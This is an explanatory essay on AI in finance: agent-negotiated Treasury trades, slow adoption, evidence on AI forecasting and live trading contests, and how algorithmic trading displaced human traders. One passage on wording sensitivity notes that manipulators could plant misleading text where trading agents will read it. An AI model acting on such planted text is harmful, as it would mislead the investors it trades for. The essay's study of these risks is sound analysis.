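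A trade announced in November suggests that relationships may be less of a barrier than traders hope. According to The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade*, an agent for Microsoft negotiated the price of US Treasury bonds with an agent for the bank BNY. Microsoft gave its agent the limits of an acceptable deal, and BNY built a system that let the two agents exchange offers and confirm that they understood the terms the same way. People approved the result. BNY's head of markets, Laide Majiyagbe, said the bank was not suggesting that trades negotiated by people would go away, and saw room for agents between those trades and ordinary electronic trading. One trade in a very standard product is only a proof of concept, but BNY plans to extend the system to currency payments, short-term secured loans and contract negotiations, where people still do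 much of the bargaining.

Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, gives a reason to take that plan seriously. In this model, automation splits a job when the machine has standardised interfaces, because people can then use its output without reconstructing how it was produced. BNY is building something close to such an interface. In a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), the economist called this unbundling the real threat to workers, since easier coordination could leave only "shells of jobs".

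Gans finds that a strong bundle can preserve the most expert job while eliminating the less expert one that used to include the automated task. A fund might keep its senior portfolio manager but stop hiring junior analysts. A person can also take the blame for a decision without having made it. If clients mainly want a person's name on the document, a firm can provide one and still let the AI decide.

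### Organisations that change slowly

Even firms that want to hand decisions to AI may take years to do it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than the technology's capabilities will, even though they expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), describing it as a technology that could transform society without being a separate species beyond human control.

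People who make this argument cite medicine as an example of a bottleneck, since AI may find new drugs much faster but clinical trials still take years. In finance, an asset manager that wanted an agent to run a portfolio would have to satisfy its risk committee, rewrite client agreements and decide who could stop the agent outside working hours. Better forecasts would not make these steps much faster.

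The US corporate bond market has changed at about this pace. Gestión reports that only 45% of trading in investment-grade bonds, those with the stronger credit ratings, is electronic. Barclays estimates that AI could help raise the share to 65% over the next few years. Izzy Conlin of the electronic trading platform Tradeweb does not yet see a world without human traders, and says that trying to quickly change what dealers and investors have done for 10 years does not work. Zornitsa Todorova of Barclays calls the shift to AI slow but certain, which suggests that its slow pace offers little reassurance in the long run.

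New firms weaken the argument further. A fund that starts with AI agents has no existing committees to persuade and no staff to retrain. It still needs a licence, clients and a bank account, but it can build its procedures around the agents from the first day. Older firms may then have to change faster than they would like or lose business.

Naqvi describes AI adoption in terms of push and pull. Falling costs and competition push firms to adopt AI, while regulation, duties to clients and professional standards shape how far and how fast they go. People have to maintain these restraints. Early choices also limit later ones. A firm that depends on one supplier's model before deciding who may overrule the model could find the arrangement hard to undo. Slow adoption is useful if firms and regulators spend the time on such questions.

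Kapoor and colleagues treat a bottleneck as a reason to ask which delays serve a purpose and which institutions need reform, and they would not want every existing job defended. They would like drug trials to be faster if that could be done safely. The same reasoning could lead a regulator to remove a human approval that had become a formality, so although they predict slow change, their argument does not guarantee that people will keep any particular decision.

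They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and on open-ended tasks. In finance, this would make AI more likely to replace people in short-term trading than in decisions about acquisitions, although directors could start following AI's advice on acquisitions without waiting for proof that it was better.

### If AI became much stronger

If AI could do all financial analysis and negotiation better and more cheaply than any person, slow organisations would only delay the shift of decisions to AI. Trades that a simple model cannot predict would offer people little protection, because a stronger system could look for the same opportunities without imitating anyone. Firms would still compete away each other's extra profits, as Grossman and Stiglitz argue, but all the firms left in the market could be using AI to make their decisions.

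Some of the bundled tasks would also no longer need a person. An AI system that could handle both the routine call and the difficult conversation would not need to pass the customer to a person halfway through. The manager's knowledge of the client would no longer be a reason to keep the manager if the system had the same knowledge and the client was happy to talk to it.

A person can hold authority over financial decisions without being the best analyst. Pension savers may want a trustee they can question, replace or sue, even if a machine would have chosen slightly better investments. That preference could persist however much AI improves. Garicano accepts in Silicon Continent that AI could in principle acquire similar authority, but notes that the courts, company registers and professional licences behind human authority took centuries to build. The law already allows companies to own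 property and be sued, so legislators would have a precedent. Giving AI a similar status would be a political choice rather than a result of better forecasts.

People also have a claim to choose the goals. An AI system might calculate that moving a pension fund from 60% shares to 80% would raise its expected return by 0.5 percentage points a year and double the chance of a severe loss (invented figures). Whether the savers should accept that trade-off cannot be calculated. They might tell the system what they want, and it might predict their answer quite well, but they still have a claim to decide because the money and the retirement are theirs.

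Competition gives firms little reason to take the choice of risk limit away from trustees, since setting it in advance delays no trades. But trustees face pressure to choose the limit the system recommends, especially if funds that took more risk have recently earned more. To resist it, they would need to understand the recommendation and be willing to accept lower returns for a while.

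## Whether AI beats people at market analysis

The argument that competition would push people out of financial decisions assumes that AI analyses markets better than people do, or soon will. Researchers have tested this by comparing AI forecasts of earnings or share prices with what happened, by letting AI choose portfolios on past data, and by letting it trade in live markets. AI has done fairly well at forecasting, extremely well on past data and mostly badly in live trading contests. The systems tested differ so much that a good result for one is weak evidence about another.

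### What counts as outperforming

One forecast is better than another if it comes closer to the outcome. Suppose an analyst forecasts that a company will earn £2.00 a share, an AI system forecasts £2.20, and the company reports £2.15. The AI missed by 5p and the analyst by 15p. But if most investors expected £2.15, the share price already reflected it, and neither forecast would have made money.

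A portfolio has to earn an excess return, meaning a return above a fair benchmark after adjusting for risk. A fund that gains 12% while the market gains 10% has fallen behind if its shares typically move 1.3 times as much as the market, because an investor could have earned about 13% by taking the same risk without any analysis. Researchers also adjust for styles, such as favouring small or fast-growing companies, because investors can buy these cheaply through index funds.

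Adjusting returns for market and style exposures can change the result completely. In *AI cannot pick stocks*, Klement describes a test in which a team from Tsinghua University had ten LLMs manage portfolios of Chinese shares. Five of the ten beat the CSI 300 index, which returned 36.9%, and Qwen 3.6 Plus returned 85.3%. After the adjustment, the best stock-picking result was Claude Opus 4.7's, at 0.2% for the whole test. The other nine models, including Qwen, had negative results, so Qwen's 48-point lead over the index did not reflect any measurable skill at choosing shares.

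Trading costs matter most for systems that trade often. A fund that replaces all its holdings every trading day, paying 0.05% to sell and 0.05% to buy, spends about 25% of its value a year on trading.

Luck is the hardest problem for short trials. A standard test calculates t = (a/s) × √T, where a is the average excess return per year, s is how much that return typically varies from year to year, and T is the length of the trial in years. Researchers usually look for a t of about 2, which an investor with no skill would reach, in one direction or the other, about one time in 20. If s is 10 percentage points, the excess return needed to reach that level depends on the length of the trial as follows:

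| Length of trial | Excess return needed, at a yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | about 100% |
| 50 trading days | 45% |
| 9 months | 23% |
| 4 years | 10% |
| 16 years | 5% |

Very few investors beat the market by 10 percentage points a year for long, so a two-week contest is too short to identify an excellent human manager or to rule out that an AI system has a modest advantage.

### Forecasting earnings and prices

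*From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, first circulated in 2021, before ChatGPT, is the best-known comparison of human analysts with AI. Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang trained an "AI analyst" on company disclosures, industry trends and economic indicators. It predicted share returns better than most human analysts, especially when there was a large amount of clear, public information. People did better when the forecast depended on institutional knowledge, as with companies in financial distress or those whose value lies in intangibles such as patents and brands. Combining the human and AI forecasts avoided many of the worst errors, so the analysts were contributing something the AI lacked.

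LLMs later made it possible to forecast from news without training a special model. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) found that a strategy based on GPT-4's reading of headlines earned about 0.34% a day before trading costs. Those costs could take much of the return, and the effect later weakened.

Earnings forecasts are harder to interpret without a baseline. Intelligent Alpha, a firm with an LLM-driven fund, gives ten models company filings, analysts' forecasts, transcripts and up to ten web searches. Business Standard reported that ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025, the best result so far. If, for example, 65% of the estimates moved up that quarter, always guessing "up" would have been almost as accurate.

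Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, report the most impressive result for an LLM. Every night from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked an unnamed leading US model to rate each company in the Russell 1000 index of large US companies from −5 to +5. The model chose its own web searches and gave its ratings before the market opened. A portfolio of the 20 highest-rated shares, updated each morning, would have gained about 50%, against 26% for the index. On an average day, 57% of the shares in the portfolio changed, but Russell 1000 shares are among the cheapest in the world to trade, and Chen and Pu estimate that trading costs would take less than a tenth of the excess return.

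The size of the excess return is less clear. The draft gives 0.184% a day in its text and 0.334% in its main results table. The table's average return would compound to over 70% across the 158 days it covers, so the smaller figure fits the reported 50% better. Even the smaller figure amounts to about 46% a year. Its t-statistic is 2.46, and luck alone would produce a result that strong about once in 70 tries. That is good evidence from a single planned test, but weaker evidence in a field where dozens of teams are trying.

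Only the highest ratings were useful. The 20 lowest-rated shares did not do measurably worse than the market, possibly because companies disguise bad news and investors on social media talk up falling shares. Broadcom and Nvidia had the highest average ratings. Chen and Pu adjust for the model's preference for growth companies and still find an excess return, but a general adjustment for growth cannot fully separate skill from a successful bet on one industry. They placed no orders, so they tested live forecasting but not trading.

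### When the model already knows the outcome

Chen and Pu collected forecasts in real time because testing an LLM on past data is unreliable. Investors normally test a strategy by running it through historical data. But if a model is asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020, its training data already covers the pandemic, the crash and the recovery. Researchers call this look-ahead bias. Telling the model to ignore that information does not remove it.

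*DatedGPT* (2026) measures look-ahead bias by comparing models trained only on text from before a given date with versions also trained on later text. The later text raised the apparent effect of DatedGPT's own signal on share returns from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points, or by about a sixth. It raised the effect of a weaker model's signal from 5.9 to 9.7 basis points, or by almost two thirds. A third type of model showed no such pattern. In these tests, look-ahead bias accounted for only part of the stronger models' apparent ability.

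Researchers can also detect lookahead bias by checking whether a model's forecasts get worse for events after its training data end. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers to score how likely it is that its training data included the outcome. For Llama 3.3 70B, whose training data end in December 2023, the score fell sharply in 2024, and the extra accuracy associated with it disappeared. The size of the bias depends on the model, the question and the wording of the prompt, so researchers cannot correct published results by a standard amount.

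Some researchers instead hide company names and dates to see whether "blindfolded" models can still trade. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, treats this as a direct test of whether a result is free of look-ahead bias. When the Tsinghua team did this, its models' stock-picking returns were close to zero or negative. But hiding the names also removes legitimate knowledge, and an experienced investor who didn't know which company they were analysing would probably do worse too.

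### Thirty years of fund portfolios

The strongest evidence that a machine could have beaten professional managers comes from a random forest, not an LLM. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a different part of the data. Ed deHaan of Stanford and three co-authors used one to build an AI analyst, which they applied to about 3,300 actively managed US share funds between 1990 and 2020. According to LeCompte, in *"Hire" an AI Analyst?*, they retrained it every year on 170 inputs, including prices, accounts, analysts' forecasts and economic data. It was trained only on data from earlier years and, unlike an LLM, not on general text that could have included later events.

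At the start of each quarter, the system sorted shares into ten groups by expected performance. It then replaced a fund's weaker holdings with similar but more promising shares, or sold the worst and put the money in an index fund. It kept each fund's main features, such as its risk level and number of shares. At the end of the quarter, the researchers recorded the result, returned the portfolio to the manager's actual holdings and repeated the process.

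Fund managers' own excess return averaged $2.8 million per fund per quarter. *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks* (Walsh, 2025) reports that an AI system's changes to their portfolios added $17.1 million, and that its portfolios beat 93% of managers over the lifetimes of their funds. The researchers found the result so implausible that they spent a year looking for mistakes. The system mostly used simple facts, such as a company's size and how much of its stock is traded, and gained its advantage by combining them in complicated ways.

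Part of the gain came from avoiding risk rather than finding better companies. McKenna reports in *This Stanford professor built a 'Terminator' AI fund manager* that when the researchers let the system choose entire portfolios, it put an average of 42% into index funds. Most active funds trail the market, so a machine can beat many managers partly by making fewer active bets, which investors could already do without AI.

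DeHaan calls the study a thought experiment. He does not predict that AI will replace most managers, but he thinks junior analysts' spreadsheet work could largely disappear within five years. The main caveat is that no other investor in the study had the same tool. Suzie Noh, a co-author, says much of the advantage would go away if every investor used it, which is consistent with Grossman and Stiglitz's argument. DeHaan also says a regulated firm cannot simply put the latest model into its workflow.

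The study also has a form of hindsight that yearly retraining cannot remove. Random forests did not exist in 1990, and the researchers chose their method and inputs after decades of work on what predicts returns, so no fund could have used this system at the time. Trading costs are a smaller worry, at least for shares in large companies. The system changed about half of each portfolio every quarter. To use invented figures, a $1 billion fund would sell $500 million of shares and buy the same amount, which would cost $2 million at 0.2% of the value traded. Small companies' rarely traded shares could cost several times as much to trade.

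Data from real funds give a more modest estimate. In *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, Hu, Rohrer and Zhang (2026) trained a neural network to predict returns from public information and measured how closely each US fund's trades followed its signals. The tenth of funds that followed the signals most closely beat the tenth that followed them least by 2.4% to 3.0% a year after adjusting for risk. These funds were competing with one another, which makes the figure a better guide to what a firm might gain. It is still a correlation, and part of the difference came from lower expenses. The funds' holdings also don't show whether a manager made the decisions with a model's advice or the firm let the model trade.

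AI may improve analysis of the next few quarters at the expense of long-term analysis. *AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment* (Huang and You, 2026) found that funds that adopted AI gathered more information about companies' near-term earnings and less about their long-term prospects. Share prices then became more informative about the near term and less informative about the long term. A pension fund investing for 40 years might gain from the first change and lose from the second.

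### Live trading

Live trading removes the risk that a model already knows the outcome, but most public trials have been short. The most famous is Alpha Arena, in which the start-up Nof1 gave LLMs $10,000 each and let them trade without human help. In the first season, which ended in November 2025, six models traded cryptocurrencies. Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and GPT-5 each lost between 42% and 59%. Together the six lost about 30% of their money.

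The next season moved to US technology shares and ran four contests over two weeks, including one that required defensive trading and one with high leverage (trading with borrowed money). The eight models were Grok 4.20, Grok 4, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3 Max. They lost about a third of their capital overall, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports that Grok 4.20 made money in all four contests, so the other seven models had only two profitable results out of 28. But the contests covered the same two weeks and the same kind of shares, so Grok 4.20's four profitable results are much weaker evidence of skill than four independent results would be.

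Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, told Business Standard that "LLMs can't really make money by themselves" and need elaborate software and data around them. Azhang said the models misjudge when to trade and how much to stake, and trade too often. In one contest, Qwen made 1,418 trades while Grok 4.20 made 158. Nof1's business is helping people build trading agents, so it benefits if customers believe a plain LLM is not enough, though its own results fit the claim.

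Other contests have had similar results. The blog Flat Circle followed 11 of them and found that at least one model made money in each, but the median model made money in only two. With enough entrants, at least one usually makes money by luck, so the median result is much more informative than the winner's.

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok, Llama, Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek families over 50 trading days from August to October 2025. Each model divided simulated money among 15 large US shares and cash, and could not borrow or bet on falling prices. All 21 made money, from 1.8% for a Qwen3 model to 6.3% for GPT-4.1, so a rising market is a more likely explanation than skill. The main results include no index for comparison, and the formula for a portfolio's value does not deduct trading costs.

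The same models also bet on Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts on events such as a recession or a ceasefire. Seventeen of the 21 lost money there, and four lost more than half. GPT-4.1, the best at shares, lost 34%. The models' rankings in the two markets were almost unrelated, as were their share returns and their scores on a popular measure of general ability. These results are roughly what one would expect if luck dominated the trial. Yu and colleagues did find that the models' Polymarket results got worse if each decision took effect several days late, which is one sign that the models were responding to real information. In shares, a two-day delay made almost no difference.

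In a seven-week contest with simulated money that ended in January 2026, GPT-5 lost 1.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.7% and DeepSeek-V3 gained 14.2%, while the S&P 500 gained 4.3%. In *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026) compare the models with funds run by two famous investors, Bill Miller and Cathie Wood, which gained about 10% and 8%. They attribute the funds' results to the investors' independent reasoning. But DeepSeek-V3 beat both funds, seven weeks is far too short to support that explanation, and two people are a poor sample of fund managers, especially when chosen from the famous ones.

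*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) concludes that LLM agents can consistently beat buying and holding, but its figures are much more mixed. Over two months, buying and holding Tesla returned 46.9%, while the best agent, using GPT-4.1, returned 40.8%. The agent did slightly better than buying and holding after adjusting for volatility, which is a reasonable measure but supports a much weaker claim. Another agent, built to imitate a hedge fund, lost 29% on Tesla and gained 40% on the cryptocurrency ether. Its results were the same with each of the five LLMs the researchers tried, so the surrounding software, rather than the model, must have determined its trades.

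The largest record comes from DX Research Group, a laboratory that builds trading agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two fleets of agents. In the first, 3,505 agents using a Qwen3 model traded their users' real money for 21 days in memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies based largely on jokes and online trends. The median account lost half its value, but each trade cost 2.3%, so a person who traded that often would also have done badly.

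From June to August 2026, the second fleet traded crypto-based contracts that track the price of an asset. It had about 100 agents active at a time, almost all using Qwen 3.7 Plus, and traded mostly with simulated money. Over four days in August, 41% of the agents' completed trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary human traders on the same exchange. Over the week, 15% of the agents' accounts were up, compared with 53% of the people's. The fleet had lost $217,000 by late July, and would have lost $148,000 even without fees. Barton and colleagues found no sign that the agents in either fleet could predict which way prices would move.

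This is one of the few live trials to compare many AI agents with many people, and the people did better. But the people were amateur traders, and most of the agents used a model chosen partly because it was cheap.

### The same news, a different trade

An LLM's output depends on the exact wording of its input, so rewording a headline without changing the facts can lead to a different trade. People are also swayed by wording, but thousands of agents using the same model might all be swayed in the same direction. Companies therefore have a reason to write announcements with the models in mind, and manipulators have a reason to plant misleading text where agents will find it.

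An AI model can give different answers to the same question. Chen and Pu repeated their question about 350 times for each of 30 shares. Averages over many answers were very stable, but the correlation between a single answer and the average was only 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A firm can average many answers, but this costs more and takes longer than asking once.

What an agent sees on its screen also affects its choices. In DX's second fleet, agents saw a short list of the assets that had risen most. They chose the third asset, the last one displayed, 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was hidden but otherwise very similar. In a separate exercise, Barton and colleagues gave three models the same recorded situations three times and required them to trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases, and two Qwen 3.7 models changed theirs in 90% to 95%. The changes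 did not hurt the results, because all three models' choices were about as good as random ones.

### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the task. Chen and Pu's model only had to rank shares, and a fixed rule determined the trades. An agent with its own account also has to decide how much to stake, whether to borrow and when to sell, and it can lose money on a good forecast by getting any of these wrong. Poor trading explains some of the losses made by DX's agents, which typically used five times leverage in both calm and volatile markets. Over 43% of their positions were up by at least 3% at some point in the first 24 hours, but about half of those ended in a loss. A simple rule that closed each position at a fixed gain or loss would have improved the average result by 0.39%, though not by enough to make the agents profitable overall.

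The systems differ even more than the tasks. DeHaan's random forest was trained only to predict returns, using decades of market data. An LLM is trained mainly to predict text, which gives it broad general knowledge of investing. DeHaan's result is therefore no evidence that a chatbot could run a pension fund, nor is Alpha Arena evidence that machines are bad at trading. Many firms would combine the two, for example by having an LLM score news reports and a specialised model weight the scores. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, expects the contest agents would do better inside a leading hedge fund, with its private research and better execution.

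Secrecy also distorts the evidence. Public contests attract start-ups that want attention, while a firm with a profitable system has strong reason to hide it. Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, has seen no trading bot with a lasting edge, but predicts that when such strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while". Academics, by contrast, have an incentive to report success, because a model that beats the market makes a more interesting paper.

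Some of the live results may also be out of date. Most of the contests used models from 2025, and none of the trials described here includes a model released since September 2026. Doug Clinton, who runs Intelligent Alpha, says the models tend to get better at predicting earnings with every release. The losses in Alpha Arena are therefore weak evidence about what the newest models could do, especially if a firm gave them good data and sensible limits on risk.

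### A trial that could settle the question

Most of the live contests compare AI with an index or with other AI systems, so they cannot show whether it beats a professional manager. A more convincing trial would give three groups the same data, permitted shares and risk limit. AI would make the decisions in the first group, people with AI advice in the second, and people without it in the third. The comparison between the first two matters most for human control, because if people with AI advice do as well as AI alone, a firm's only gain from removing the people is saving their pay.

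The trial would also need to be long. Suppose AI beats its benchmark by 2 percentage points a year, and the lead typically varies by 4 points from year to year. Reaching a t-statistic of 2 would take 16 years. Running many portfolios at once would shorten this, but not in proportion to their number, because a crash or a rally affects all of them together. Barton and colleagues found that treating each trade as independent made their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. Firms would replace their models many times in 16 years, so the trial would have to test a fixed procedure for choosing and updating models rather than any one model.

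The organisers would have to place large, real orders, since a strategy that works with $10,000 may move prices against itself with $1 billion. They would also have to deduct computing and trading costs. In the DX exercise, running 416 situations cost $8.25 with Qwen 3.7 Plus and $203.61 with Claude Fable 5, with no measurable difference in the quality of the decisions. Finally, they would have to register every entrant in advance and publish all the results, so that nobody could leave out the losers.

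Finally, rivals would need similar AI, since an advantage measured while few others have the tool comes partly from being early. The organisers could report the gap between the groups each year, along with an estimate of AI's share of trading in the market.

Nobody is likely to run this trial, and firms will not wait for one. Clients often judge a fund on one to three years of returns, and luck can easily outweigh skill over that period. A few lucky years could therefore draw money to AI-run funds.

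## What automated trading did to human traders

The shift to automated trading is the closest precedent for what AI might do to fund managers. In the 1990s, people on exchange floors and at bank trading desks still handled most trades. Within about 20 years, programs were doing most of this work in the largest markets. Traders lost control of when, where and at what price to trade, and many lost their jobs. People still decided what a program should try to achieve, how much it could risk and how much money it would get, but few programs of that period could have made those decisions.

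### How much trading programs do

ESMA (2021), the EU's markets regulator, collected figures from 52 trading venues and found that high-frequency trading made up about 60% of the volume of shares traded in 2018 and 2019. High-frequency trading is the fastest kind of algorithmic trading, in which programs send many orders a second over equipment built to minimise delays. Slower programs accounted for some of the remaining volume.

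The best figures on futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, come from staff at the US regulator. *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2019) uses transaction records from the Chicago exchange group CME to compare two periods, each starting in November and lasting two years.

| Type of future | Automated share, 2014–16 | Automated share, 2016–18 |
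|---|---|---|
| Currencies | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| Share indices | 71.6% | 73.7% |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% |
| Agriculture | 48.5% | 55.5% |

Most currency trading takes place outside exchanges, and people do more of it than they do of exchange trading. According to *The FX trade execution landscape* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements, 59% of currency trading was electronic in April 2025, almost the same as three years earlier. That figure includes trades people make by clicking on prices on a screen, so the share traded by programs must be smaller. Traders still arrange deals by voice when an order is large enough to move the price or a client wants unusual terms.

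Estimates of how much trading the programs do vary with the definition. The TRADE's *Beyond the Data* repeats estimates of 60–73% for US shares and 40–50% for European shares. The European figure is lower than ESMA's figure for high-frequency trading alone. In India, algorithms recently handled 57% of share trades, up from less than half a couple of years earlier, according to exchange data cited in Angel One's *Algo Trading Now Makes Up 57% of Equity Cash*.

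All of these figures overstate how many investment decisions machines make, because fast traders buy and resell the same shares. Suppose that a pension fund sells 1,000 shares to a high-frequency firm, which sells them to another fund a few seconds later. The firm is the buyer in one trade and the seller in the other, so it accounts for half the trading. If the shares pass through three such firms, the firms account for three quarters. In both cases, people made the only two investment decisions, which were one fund's decision to sell and the other's decision to buy. Haynes and Roberts found that large automated traders in many futures held their positions for much less than a day, and often for under a minute, while manual traders typically held theirs much longer.

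### Which decisions moved to machines

EU law defines algorithmic trading by the decisions a program makes, such as whether to start an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. According to ESMA, a program that only tells a trader about an opportunity does not count, provided the trade itself is not automated.

How much people delegate to a trading program depends on what the program does. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Foucault, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2025) sorts trading algorithms into four types. The last column of the table lists decisions that people typically still make.

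| Job | What the program decides | What people typically decide |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | When, where and in what pieces to trade a large order | What to buy or sell, and how much |
| Market making | The prices at which the firm offers to buy and sell, and when to change them | Which markets to enter and how large a position to allow |
| Arbitrage | Whether related prices are out of line, and the trades that profit from the gap | Which assets to compare and how much capital to commit |
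| Directional trading | Which assets to buy or sell, based on a forecast | Which data and model to use, and the risk limit |

The broker's program that sells the carmaker's shares only executes the portfolio manager's decision. With a market maker's program, no person decides on individual trades. People influence those trades only by designing the program, setting its limits and stopping it.

Trading also remains more manual when an order has several parts. In CME's main S&P 500 future, programs handled 77% of the volume in simple trades but 32% in spread trades, which combine two or more contracts. Finextra's *Goldman fires 30 equities traders as electronic volumes rise* describes a similar division at Goldman Sachs during an early round of job cuts. Clients sent routine orders to machines and brought large, difficult ones to people. The bank moved some of its traders' work to staff who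 helped clients choose between the two.

### How many traders lost their jobs

According to MIT Technology Review (2017), Goldman Sachs's New York desk for trading US shares employed 600 traders in 2000 and two by early 2017. Programs supported by 200 computer engineers had replaced the rest. In currency trading, the bank found that one engineer could replace four traders.

The 600 traders bought and sold on the orders of large clients and never decided what those clients should own, so the clients kept control of their investments when the traders lost their jobs. The traders lost their control over how orders were carried out, and some of their influence passed to the engineers, who decided how the programs would behave.

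Goldman's desk was also an extreme case. IBTimes UK's *Barclays, HSBC, BNP Paribas among others cut front office staff* (2016) gives the research firm Coalition's counts of front-office staff at the 12 largest investment banks. Front-office staff bring in revenue and include salespeople and researchers as well as traders.

| Business | Front-office staff, 2011 | Front-office staff, 2016 | Change |
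|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds, currencies and commodities | 27,100 | 18,300 | −32% |
| Shares | 21,400 | 18,800 | −12% |
| Advice on mergers and raising capital | 20,600 | 17,700 | −14% |
| Total | 69,100 | 54,800 | −21% |

The share-trading business shrank slightly less than the advisory business, where machines did little of the work. If automation had been the main cause, share trading should have shrunk much more. Reuters' *More fixed income business but 7 percent fewer traders at big banks* (2017) attributes the job losses to tighter regulation and cost-cutting after the financial crisis as well as automation. However, share trading began automating well before 2011, so the table may miss many earlier losses.

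Staff numbers later levelled off. The 12 banks had 49,000 front-office staff in early 2020 (Coalition, 2020), and the top investment banks had 51,000 in mid-2025, about the same as a year earlier (Crisil Coalition Greenwich, *In The News*). In mid-2024, 17,400 of them worked in advice and capital-raising (S&P Global, 2024), which leaves roughly 34,000 in the trading businesses, about 30% fewer than in 2011.

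Banks also kept some traders even when doing so looked unprofitable. Staff on the desks for the main currencies fell by 30% between 2010 and 2017, to 2,467, but rose slightly in 2017 even though revenue fell by 21%. In *Currency Traders Get Respite From Job Cuts as Revenue Sinks* (BloombergQuint, 2018), Coalition's research director said that banks could not operate without a full currency service. A currency desk can be worth keeping because it brings clients to the rest of the bank.

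Forecasts of further automation have been a poor guide to employment. In 2017, Marty Chavez, a senior Goldman executive, expected investment banking to be automated next. Goldman had mapped 146 steps in taking a company public, many of them "begging to be automated". Yet the largest banks had only about 300 fewer people in advice and capital-raising in mid-2024 than in 2016. Automating many steps of a job evidently did not remove the need for the person who did the rest, as Garicano's account of strong bundles would predict.

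Newer AI has not yet reversed this. In July, Crisil Coalition Greenwich (2026) found no sign that AI was slowing hiring on US share-trading desks, and 52% of brokers expected to add staff who deal with clients' orders. But trading volumes were close to a record, and desks might have hired more people without AI. Staff counts at banks also exclude the independent firms that have taken over part of the market. *Algos Are 'Dominating' Buy-Side Currency Trading, Report Says* (Johnson, 2026) reports that about a quarter of investors' currency desks use or plan to use such firms.

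### The race for speed

Competition removed people most completely from decisions where a tiny delay loses money. Suppose firm A offers to sell 1,000 shares at £10.00. News then raises the shares' value to £10.02, and A and a rival, B, see the news at the same moment.

1. A sends a message to cancel its offer, which is now too cheap. Traders call such an offer a stale price.
2. B sends an order to buy at £10.00 before A can cancel.
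3. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so whichever arrives first succeeds.
4. If B's order arrives first, B gains £20 and A loses £20. If A's message arrives first, nobody trades.

Suppose that this happens 100,000 times a year, with each firm making the stale offer half the time. If the firms are equally fast, their gains and losses cancel out. If B pays £400,000 a year for a faster connection, B catches all 50,000 of A's stale offers and protects its own. B gains £1 million, or £600,000 after paying for the connection, and A loses £1 million. A can stop the losses by buying the same connection, but then each firm is £400,000 a year poorer than when they started. Neither can safely stop paying unless the other does. They can recover the money only from other investors, by buying at slightly lower prices and selling at slightly higher ones.

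*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured races between traders on the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary market data include only successful orders and cancellations, so they don't show who lost. The study used about 2.2 billion messages between traders and the exchange, which covered 43 trading days in 2015 and included failed attempts. It looked for cases in which at least two traders tried to trade at or cancel the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

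Each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest UK companies, had an average of 537 trading races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). A person takes roughly a fifth of a second to react, which is at least 20,000 times as long. A firm that required a person to approve each price change would lose nearly every race.

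The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races cost other investors about 0.5 basis points of the value they trade, or around £2,650 on the pension fund's £50 million sale. Removing the races, for example by processing orders in frequent batches, would reduce what investors pay to trade immediately by 17%. In total, the races were worth about £60 million a year in the UK and an estimated $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. The global figure is much less certain because it is extrapolated from nine weeks of trading at one exchange, and the study's estimates under other assumptions range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

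Six firms won 82% of the trading races but also lost many, so even the fastest firms had reason to keep investing. The race therefore fits very well with the argument that better market analysis would crowd people out.

Speed matters little to slower investors. A pension fund that holds shares for years can pay half a basis point on each trade and hardly notice. As in the example of the ten-minute review, speed gave such funds almost no reason to stop having people choose investments. Investors have gained from automation overall, because trading costs fell substantially as markets became electronic, even though races between fast traders kept them from falling further.

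### Chinese funds that outgrew their human rivals

In China, human fund managers have recently faced competition from quantitative funds, which choose investments with statistical models and algorithms rather than a manager's judgement. In 2025, these funds beat human managers by more than 20 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *China quant funds draw billions as AI trounces human traders*. The quantitative funds' assets more than doubled in less than a year to over 2.6 trillion yuan, about a third of China's hedge fund industry. In May 2026, one of the largest, Ubiquant, raised 2.6 billion yuan for a new fund in under two hours.

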